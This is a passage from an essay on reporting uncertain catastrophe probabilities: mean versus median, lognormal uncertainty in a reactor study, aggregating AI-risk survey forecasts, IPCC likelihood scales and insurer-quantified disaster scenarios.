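Narayanan and Kapoor mention another reason why forecasts may seem inflated. A forecaster who is unsure of a probability and wants the best expected score should report the mean of her distribution. They suggest the median might be closer to what people mean by her "true belief", but the mean is the right number for a decision about expected loss.

The log-uniform prior in the running example runs from 0.01% to 10%. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(0.01% × 10%), or 0.32%, and its mean is 1.45%. If the precaution costs 10 units, the break-even probability is 1%. The expected loss without the precaution, calculated from the mean, is 14.5 units, so the government should pay. If the government used the median instead, the expected loss would appear to be only 3.2 units and it would refuse.

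The mean is the right figure to use because it gives the expected number of catastrophes. If a government faces 100 separate dangers of this kind, with probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%, it should expect about 1.45 catastrophes, costing 1,450 units. Guarding against all 100 dangers would cost 1,000. Multiplying the median by 100 gives only about a third of a catastrophe. The median is too low because most of the expected catastrophes come from the minority of dangers with high probabilities, and the median would be the same whether those probabilities were 1% or 10%.

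Rasmussen's team described the reactor study's results with *log-normal* distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and reported medians. Some readers mistook the medians for means and so underestimated the predicted failure rates. Lewis and colleagues considered this a problem of unclear writing, since anyone who knows the whole distribution can calculate both.

Understating the uncertainty in a catastrophe probability can also understate the expected loss. Suppose the reported probability of a core melt, 1 in 20,000, is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 5th and 95th percentiles are a factor of five below and above it. The mean is then 1.6 times the median, or about 1 in 12,400. If the factor should have been 25, the mean is 6.8 times the same median, or about 1 in 2,900. An engineer who estimates the median correctly but understates the uncertainty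 can therefore understate the expected loss more than fourfold.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, shows how far apart the averages can be. It uses a survey of 42 people, who each gave probabilities for six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. The essay also reports 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one picked at random for each step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk. About half of the simulations gave a probability below 3%, and about 5% gave 50% or more.

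Both numbers summarize the same answers. When the simulation picks answers independently, the ordinary mean of the products is the product of the means, so it must be close to 18.7%. A government choosing once, with a fixed loss, should use that figure if it accepts the survey and the six steps. Very low answers strongly influence the 1.6%, which is a geometric mean. The essay replaces answers of 0% with 1% so that they can be converted to odds. Without that change, a single simulated result of zero would have made the geometric mean zero. The essay's more useful finding is that the answers leave room for both a very low risk and a very high one. That is a reason to find out which is true, and the essay recommends spending more on doing so.

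The median has other uses, such as betting on whether the true probability is above or below a given value. In the log-uniform example, it is equally likely to be above or below 0.32%. An analyst also gets the same median by working with the logarithm of the probability and converting back, whereas averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean.

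A few extreme answers or typing errors have little effect on a panel's median. The median also shows how a vote would go. If more than half of the members put the probability above the break-even point, a majority would pay. But the median can hide a worried minority. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, another quarter between 3% and 12%, and a third quarter between 0.25% and 3%. Their mean was therefore at least (12 + 3 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or 3.8%, and probably much higher. An official who wants a single probability from the panel still has to decide how much weight each member deserves, and an ordinary mean weights them all equally.

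### Ways of reporting doubt

The same state of knowledge can be reported in very different ways. The table uses the log-uniform prior again, with the original price of 20 units and a break-even probability of 2%.

| Format | Possible wording | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | "1.45%" | How sure the analyst is |
| Median | "0.32%" | The expected loss |
| Full range | "0.01% to 10%" | Which parts of the range are more likely |
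| 90% interval | "0.014% to 7.1%" | The mean, and what lies beyond the ends |
| Chance of being above break-even | "23% likely to exceed 2%" | How far above 2% it might be |

A single number is the easiest kind of estimate to use, but also the easiest to misuse. A range shows more of the uncertainty, but readers need to know what it covers. It may cover every probability consistent with the evidence, the middle 90% of one analyst's distribution, or the views of most members of a panel. If a report gives the tournament's quartiles without explaining them, a reader might conclude that no expert put the risk above 12%, although a quarter of them put it at 12% or higher.

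The IPCC rates the probability of a finding separately from the quality of the support for it. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. A separate scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Confidence in this sense is much like Keynes's weight of evidence. For its 2021 range for climate sensitivity, the panel had high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end, so the upper end is more likely to be revised.

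The likelihood scale is less suitable for rare catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9% and one in a billion, although a government might spend heavily to prevent the first risk and nothing to prevent the second. An official told only that extinction by AI is "exceptionally unlikely" could not tell whether the risk was above Jones's break-even point. The confidence scale doesn't have this problem, and scientists could use it alongside exact figures or orders of magnitude.

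All of these formats assume that somebody has described the event. For dangers that nobody has listed, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing detailed stories about possible disasters and asking insurance underwriters to quantify them. The proposal builds on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One of the programme's scenarios describes a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the area affected. The paper adds a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.

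In Carpenter and colleagues' procedure, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to underwriters, who estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the results, publishes them and writes another scenario. Each round adds to the set of events that somebody has imagined. The writers and the underwriters are meant to stay independent, so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague fear has to become a specific chain of events before anyone can estimate its probability and loss.

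The underwriters' probabilities are still judgements. A scenario as detailed as a bomb at one street corner at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday has a probability of almost zero, however dangerous terrorism is, so the underwriters need to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks. The classes must not overlap, or the agency will count the same danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that some disasters will remain unimagined. If twenty new scenarios in a row add almost nothing to the total expected loss, the agency has some reason to think its list is nearly complete, but the scenario writers may all have overlooked the same thing.

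### What a usable report contains

To apply a published probability to her own decision, an official first needs an exact description of the event. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 had an aggregate forecast of 96% when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. The reactor study is also easy to misread, because it gave a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for a melted core but 1 in 3 million for an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards.

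The meaning of a reported probability also depends on its period and unit. The experts' 3% by 2100 is 0.39% per decade at a constant rate, and 1 in 20,000 per reactor is 1 in 200 for a hundred reactors. A report should also state which precautions it assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the probability of an asteroid disaster might be close to zero if governments are sure to deflect any asteroid they find, but this is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, the analyst has to estimate the risk without it. This is harder for AI, where it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

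A report should give the prior and the evidence separately, so that an official who rejects the prior can replace it and keep the evidence, as Annan and Hargreaves did with climate sensitivity. If the report gives only the posterior, she has to accept or reject the whole calculation. She also needs the range of answers that other reasonable assumptions would give, including an allowance for model error, and the mean if she intends to calculate an expected loss. The report should compare these figures with the break-even probability of at least one real decision, because a range that is too wide for one decision may be narrow enough for another.

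A report on the running example could meet these requirements in a few lines. It might give a 1.45% probability that the catastrophe happens in the next ten years if the government takes no new precaution. This is the mean of a log-uniform prior from 0.01% to 10%, and no data have changed it since the analysts set those bounds. Raising the floor to 0.1% makes the mean 2.15%, and a uniform prior over the original range makes it 5.0%. Paying 20 units for full protection is worthwhile above 2%. An official who reads this can see that new evidence about the floor could reverse the recommendation, and that protection would be worth buying under all three sets of assumptions at a price of 10 units but under none of them at 60.
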